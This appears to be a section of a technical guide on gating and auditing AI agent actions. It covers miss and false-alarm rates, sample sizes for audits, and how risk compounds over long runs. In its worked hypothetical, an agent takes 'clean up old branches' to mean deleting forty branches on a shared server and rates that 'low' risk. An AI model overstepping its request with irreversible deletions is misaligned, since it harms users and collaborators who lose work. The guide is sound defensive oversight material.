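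The developer should also set a limit on false alarms, because a gate can miss few risky actions simply by stopping nearly everything. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared several safeguards on AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection. One, Sentinel, missed 5.0 percent of risky cases but flagged 89.8 percent of harmless ones. The paper's own method missed 3.9 percent of risky cases and flagged 36.7 percent of harmless ones.

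### How many dangerous actions an audit needs

Finding no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding no misses among n dangerous actions is (1 − m)ⁿ, assuming that the cases are independent. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 percent. When n is large, it is approximately

upper bound = 3 / n.

A developer who finds no misses in 60 dangerous actions can claim a miss rate under 5 percent. Claiming a rate under 1 percent requires no misses in 300 such actions.

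*SkillVetBench* (2026) tested a model that looks for malicious "skills", which are add-ons for agents. The model caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones, but the reported 95 percent intervals still allow a miss rate of up to about 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of up to about 15 percent. The formula above gives a slightly smaller upper limit for the miss rate, 3.8 percent, because it uses a one-sided interval.

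A good rater can also fail a small audit. An agent with a true miss rate of 2 percent would have a 70 percent chance of missing at least one of 60 dangerous actions. With one miss, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 8 percent, and the developer would need about 95 cases in total, with no further misses, to claim a rate under 5 percent. In an audit of 300 cases, the developer could still make that claim with up to 8 misses, and the same agent would pass about 85 percent of the time.

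All of these numbers are counts of dangerous actions, which are rare in ordinary use. The miss rate is therefore more practical to estimate in a sandbox, with realistic tasks that lead the agent to propose dangerous actions of its own.

Audits of real use are still necessary because they can reveal dangers that the sandbox tests left out, but a purely random sample is inefficient. Suppose 100,000 approved actions include 10 undetected dangerous ones. Reviewing 1,000 actions at random would find 0.1 of them on average. If 8 of the 10 are among 1,000 deletions and payments, reviewing those 1,000 would find all 8. Auditors should also review a smaller random sample of the other actions, since the rules for choosing what to review may miss some kinds of danger.

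### How misses add up over a long run

A low error rate per action can become a high one per task. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the gate misses 10 percent of those. One action in 10,000 is then dangerous and undetected. The chance that a run of N actions contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

| Actions | Chance of at least one undetected dangerous action |
|---|---|
| 40 (a typical Claude Code session) | 0.4% |
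| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

A company whose employees run 250 typical sessions a day would therefore have about one undetected dangerous action a day.

Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, analyzed over 12,000 actions by five models on 93 software setup tasks and found security problems in 21 percent of runs. If each model attempted each task once, the runs averaged about 26 actions. At that length, a problem in 0.9 percent of actions would be enough to affect 21 percent of runs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

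The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one false belief can cause several. An agent that wrongly thinks it owns a folder might delete twenty files in it. If mistakes cluster this way, fewer runs would contain one at the same average error rate, but those runs would do more damage.

Developers can instead start with the risk they will accept per run. To keep the chance of an undetected dangerous action below 1 percent over a run of 1,000 actions, they can allow no more than about one action in 100,000 to be both dangerous and undetected. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the agent must miss fewer than 1 percent of the dangerous ones. Supporting that miss rate takes 300 dangerous test cases without a miss.

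### Applying the procedure to the branch deletion

In the branch example, the agent takes "clean up old branches" to cover forty branches on the shared server, so it rates deleting them "low".

The rule requires a separate check for any deletion on the shared server, regardless of the agent's rating. The gate makes its own list of the forty branches and finds three whose contents are not in the main code. The classifier receives this list, the command and the user's request. It blocks the command because the request doesn't clearly cover the shared server. The agent then asks the user whether they meant the server or only their laptop, and mentions the three branches with unfinished work.

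Suppose instead that the main code already contained everything in the forty branches, and that the user had pasted in the branch names and asked the agent to delete those branches from the server. The gate could confirm that nothing would be lost, the classifier could match the names to the command, and the deletion would run without interrupting anyone.

For branches on the user's laptop, the developer might use the agent's rating to decide whether a deletion can run. The gate first backs up each branch, so a wrong deletion takes about two minutes to undo. The deletion runs if the agent rates it "low". If the agent notices that someone changed one of the branches yesterday and rates the deletion "high", the deletion goes to the classifier.

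The developer needs to test the agent's ratings before granting this permission. If the agent cleans up laptop branches 20 times a month and 2 of those clean-ups are dangerous, collecting 60 dangerous cases from real use would take two and a half years. The developer can instead set up sandbox projects in which some old-looking branches contain unfinished work, and run the agent until it has proposed 60 dangerous deletions. If it rates all 60 "high", its miss rate on such cases is probably below 5 percent. That may be acceptable for a mistake that takes two minutes to fix, if false alarms are also within the developer's limit.

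The permission covers only deletions of laptop branches that have a backup, and only by the version of the agent that passed the test. If the company switches to a new model, these deletions need the separate check again until the new model passes the test too.
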